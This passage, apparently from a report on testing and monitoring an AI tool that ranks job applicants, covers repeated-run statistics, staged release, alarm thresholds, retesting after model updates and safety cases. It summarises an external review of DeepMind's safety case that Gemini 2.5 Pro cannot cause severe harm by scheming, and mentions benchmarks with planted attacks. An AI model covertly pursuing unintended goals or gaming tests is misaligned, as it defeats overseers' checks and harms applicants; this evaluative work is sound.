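separate CVs, where ρ measures how closely runs of the same CV agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 250 CVs, five runs each and ρ = 0.8, the 1,250 results are worth about 298 CVs. The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each CV and count that CV once.

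Repeated runs help measure reliability. If Version B handles a case correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it gets the case right five times in a row only 59% of the time. The 90% figure is the one that applies to an individual applicant, who goes through the ranking once. For a rule that must never fail, such as the ban on unapproved rejections, one failure in any run fails the test. Even when n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 2% after 150 tests.

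### Staged release and monitoring

These numbers also determine how long a trial should last. In the first stage, Version B could rank real applications for six weeks while recruiters work without seeing its rankings. That protects applicants, but it can't show whether recruiters trust the rankings too much. In the second stage, recruiters therefore use the rankings for one type of vacancy before the firm extends them to the rest.

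OpenAI also has three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before releasing its most capable models, the company also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use.

Each measure that the firm monitors after launch needs a threshold and an action to take if the measure crosses it. The figures here are examples, and the firm should set its own before launch, when nobody has a reason to defend the system.

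| Measure | Investigate | Act at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of selection rates, last 2,500 applicants | Below 0.90 | Below 0.80: recruiters rank by hand |
| Letters with an unsupported claim, weekly sample of 100 | 2 | 5: recruiters check every letter against the file |
| Requests that the model refuses | 1% | 5%: return to the previous model version |
| Typical time a recruiter spends on a rejection | Under 60 seconds | Under 20 seconds: pause rejections |

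The limits in the first column have to allow for chance. If Version B has the same 30% chance of selecting each person in two equally large groups, the ratio still falls below 0.90 in about 4% of such samples. A firm that tracks four characteristics over nine separate samples a year therefore has about a 77% chance of at least one false alarm. That is acceptable if the alarm only starts an investigation. A fair system's ratio would almost never fall below 0.80 by chance, so the firm can justify responding immediately when it does.

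Complaints can reveal faults that no measure covers. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners increasingly record user-reported failures in internal databases. For Version B, three complaints about missing certificates in one week might reveal a parser fault before any ratio changed.

### What to rerun when the model changes

When the provider changes the model, the firm should repeat every test whose result depends on the model's output. These include fact extraction on CVs with known answers, the name-swap and file-format tests, the 300 complete cases and the share of refusals. The verifier should be retested too if it runs on the same model. The firm should also repeat the tests of the approval gate and the permissions. Neither contains a model, but a new model may fill in tool calls differently, and these tests take minutes.

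To test an update, staff should run the old version twice on the same cases to see how often its decisions change, then run the new version on those cases. If the old version changes its decision on 6% of CVs between runs and the new version differs from it on 7%, the update has changed little. If the new version differs on 20%, recruiters should read the cases that changed. McNemar's test can show whether the changes run mostly in one direction, such as from selected to rejected. To see whether the changes favour one group, staff also have to compare those among men with those among women.

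Live data arrives too slowly for this, because detecting a five-point gap takes another five or six weeks after each update, and by then the provider may have changed the model again. When the provider gives no notice, a sudden shift in the results of the weekly test applications should trigger a run of the full set. The firm should also replace some of the 300 cases every few months, because staff who keep adjusting the prompt until it passes will end up fitting it to those particular cases.

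### Checklist, audit or safety case

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough, and the simplest tool for that is a checklist. In their 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues recommended designing ethical risk checklists with the practitioners who will use them. A checklist works well for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stop control has an owner, but badly for questions like whether the ranking is fair. People in a hurry can also fill it in without thinking, like the staff whom Nahar and colleagues watched completing templates after the work was done.

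An external auditor has less to gain from a launch. According to the same roadmap, auditors need either a model they can interpret or access to its datasets, code and documents. The firm can show an auditor its own prompts and traces but not the provider's model, so a complete audit of Version B would need the provider's cooperation.

Some providers have started to let outside organizations assess their models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI has also backed California bills on standards for AI auditors and on independent safety assessments. The firm cannot learn from any of these measures how the model will rank its applicants.

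A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The firm might claim that Version B never sends a rejection without a recruiter's approval. It would argue that every route to a rejection passes through the gate and that the gate compares the exact text. The evidence would be the 300 test letters, the fault-injection results and a list of the tools that can end an application. A reviewer then looks for a "defeater", a fact that breaks the argument. For example, if the applicant portal sends its own notice when someone closes an application, the claim is false even if the gate passes all 300 tests.

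In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI described the safety reviews it uses between its three stages. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold a release. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

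A developer that writes its own safety case may slant it towards release. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as the risks, and shows what external reviewers can find. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months.

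They found that the case did not define "severe harm". It also did not specify whether "the model" included its tools, memory and guardrails, so a reader could not tell which system the company had judged safe. The case did not set out how long its conclusion would hold, although developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it assumes to be weak.

The reviewers also disputed a central premise, that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans to cause severe harm. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone concealing anything.

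The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing analysis may exist inside the company. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. Still, the objection seems right about cases that only the developer reads, but much weaker for published ones. The reviewers could challenge DeepMind's premises because the company had written them down, and a completed checklist would not have included them.

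A full review on this scale took about four person-months, which is too much for one recruitment tool. The firm can borrow its most useful step, the counter-case, in which two people who did not build Version B spend a few days writing the best argument that it is unsafe. The compliance officer then reads the original case and the counter-case before approving the launch. The approval should name the model version and prompt it covers, and expire when either changes.

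### How researchers have validated their architectures

The published architectures have passed much weaker tests than the ones described here.

| Method | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping | The Australian group matched its reference architecture to one chatbot | The design has a place for each part of an existing system |
| Expert opinion | Researchers asked practitioners for feedback on new responsible-AI tools | People who do the work find the idea plausible |
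| Prototype | Yu and colleagues built an investment assistant, and Tallam built a decision engine | Software can enforce the rules |
| Field trial | None for these architectures | The design reduces harm in ordinary use |

The prototypes provide the best of this evidence. Yu and colleagues finalized their architecture before the evaluation, so they could not adjust it to fit the results. But their prototype used only seven of the ten areas of responsibility, and they describe the findings as initial evidence that does not show the architecture is complete. Tallam proposes a fuller test that would measure safety and usefulness together on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

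None of these evaluations compares harm or error in the same system with and without the architecture. The closest evidence concerns single components. Zhang and colleagues, for example, reduced inconsistent decisions by up to 44% by controlling the file format in which documents reached the AI service, without retraining any model. Taking a vote among several answers helped only a little. Such results justify particular components, but components may overlap or interfere, as the redaction program and the address check did. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to evaluate responsible-AI measures as complete systems in real workplaces.

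A firm of this size could run such a comparison itself by randomly assigning applications to two versions of the letter writer, one with the retrieval links and the verifier and one without. Recruiters would check every letter from both versions before it goes out. If 2% of the plain version's letters contain an unsupported claim and the full version halves that rate, the comparison requires about 2,300 letters per version by the same formula. At 2,000 applications a month, that would take ten weeks.
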